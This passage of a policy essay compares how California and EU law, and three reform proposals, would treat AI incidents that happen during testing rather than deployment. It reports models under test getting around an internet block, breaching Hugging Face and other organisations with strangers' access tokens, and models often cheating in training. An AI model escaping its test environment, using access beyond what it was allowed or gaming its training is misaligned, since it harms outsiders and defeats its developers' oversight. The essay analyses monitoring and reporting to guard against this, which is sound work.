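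The obstacle in California is how much harm an incident must cause before the law requires a report. Suppose a model under test escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer would have to report the death to California, and the form would record whether the incident involved internal use. In the EU, the developer could argue that the AI Act did not yet apply.

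If a released model stole a small company's customer records, the developer would probably have to report the theft in the EU as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the harm could fall far below California's threshold. California's law covers more of a model's life cycle but fewer kinds of harm than the EU's. The Hugging Face breach is difficult to fit under either law because it happened during a test and physically injured nobody.

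### Three ways to change the boundary

One proposal is to restrict incident monitoring to production and create separate rules for development. California's legislators come closest to this. They defined deployment as making a model available to others, then added duties for internal use. OpenAI's current framework is similar, with different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Scannell's reading of EU law also lends some support to the proposal, since new rules would be necessary if the Act does not cover tests, but he was interpreting the law rather than proposing a change.

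METR supports addressing risks throughout a model's development and use. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, better monitoring inside companies, stronger protection for model weights, and more openness about how developers manage these risks. It considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. OpenAI moved towards METR's position after the breach by extending monitoring to more training and testing. Anthropic also now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

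Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and loss of control in AI, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies building the most advanced systems will use them internally first, making internal deployment a major source of both benefits and risks. Its later legal analysis argues that the EU's AI Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use the output of a system deployed internally outside the EU.

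These proposals give different results for the two breaches and for a harmless fault that OpenAI found in its training records. On 8 May, a model in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, but OpenAI had blocked its access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The model tried to get around the block and failed, and nobody outside the company was harmed.

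| Event | Separate rules for development | Monitoring throughout a model's life | Internal deployment counts as deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | An incident under the development rules | Within monitoring from the first warning | Outside the scope, because the models were under test |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Incidents under the development rules | Within monitoring from the first attack | Outside the scope, for the same reason |
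| The training fault of 8 May | A development fault to record and repair | An alert to investigate | Outside the scope, because nobody relied on the model |

The table applies each proposal separately, but they can be combined. METR, for example, asks for wider monitoring but does not ask developers to count test failures and customers' injuries in one total.

### What each change would cost

Separate rules for development would keep the count of incidents in production clear. They could also require controls that make sense only in a laboratory, such as checking before a test starts that it has no internet connection.

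Someone would still have to write those rules and decide what they cover. A company might call a trial on customers "development" if the development rules were less strict. Separate teams could also fail to share what they learn. Sol was both a product and a model under test, so dangerous behavior that testers discovered could affect customers the same day. A workable system would require the testing team to tell the production team about any fault that might affect users.

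Monitoring a model throughout its life would have had the best chance of detecting the breaches early. It could also have drawn attention to the training fault on 8 May, 18 days before other models succeeded in reaching the internet by a similar route. But the fault would have been easy to miss, because models often try to cheat during training.

Suppose a training run involves 2 million attempts a week and the model cheats in 1 percent of them. A perfect monitor would produce 20,000 genuine alerts a week, which would take 1,000 hours to read at three minutes each. Reviewers could therefore struggle with thousands of true alarms about behaviour that harms nobody, whereas in production they mainly struggle with false alarms because serious harm is rare.

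Developers therefore have to rank the alerts by severity. A note to the engineers may be enough when a model copies an answer from a file inside its own test, but someone should look immediately when a model tries to leave the test, even if the attempt fails. OpenAI now does this, with round-the-clock alerts for the most serious cases, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary.

OpenAI says this level of monitoring has taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research, and it is using significantly more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. Smaller developers may not have the resources for the same coverage. They could start with tests that involve hacking, long periods without supervision or any possible route to the internet, since a mistake that is harmless in a closed environment can become a break-in once the model gets out of it.

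Counting internal deployment as deployment would take fewer resources than monitoring every training run. It would cover staff who use a model for real work, including the users of OpenAI's long-running model. The working definition of deployment already includes them because it is based on real work. But counting internal deployment would not have covered either of the 2026 breaches, because nobody was relying on the models' work when the models attacked the outside organisations.

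One could extend "internal deployment" to cover every time a developer runs a model on its own computers. That definition would include both breaches, but it would also count almost every test as deployment. The term would then no longer distinguish a model that engineers rely on from one they are still trying out.

Changing the legal definition of deployment could also have unintended effects. If internal use counted as deployment under SB 53, a developer might have to publish its transparency report before its own staff could use a new frontier model for ordinary work. This would give the public earlier warning, but it could reveal a secret project to competitors or attackers. METR acknowledges that openness sometimes conflicts with security. Legislators could avoid part of this problem by applying monitoring and incident-reporting duties to internal use without making every publication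 duty apply earlier.

### Letting outside harm decide

The best answer to the 2026 cases is for developers to monitor a model closely wherever it might reach outsiders, but count incidents in production separately from those in development. If a model harms an outsider, the developer should have the same duty to warn that person and report the event whether the model was deployed or being tested.

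The AI Incident Database already takes part of this approach, since it can include test failures that affect outsiders. Under the same rule, the training fault of 8 May would stay in OpenAI's development records, and the breaches of Hugging Face and the three other organisations would count as development incidents. Neither the fault nor the breaches would raise the incident rate for customers' use of the models.

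This rule would still leave difficult decisions about small harms. A model under test might send one unwanted request to a public website without causing any damage. Requiring developers to report every such request to a regulator would again produce the large number of trivial reports that the European Commission wants to avoid. Developers could record such requests internally and report only unauthorised access, loss of data, disruption or other significant harm.

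The events of 26 May would have met that threshold. Once OpenAI discovered that models had used strangers' access tokens, it would have had to warn Hugging Face and the affected users, even though the models were only in a research run. If OpenAI had discovered this promptly, Hugging Face could have received that warning more than six weeks before the larger breach.
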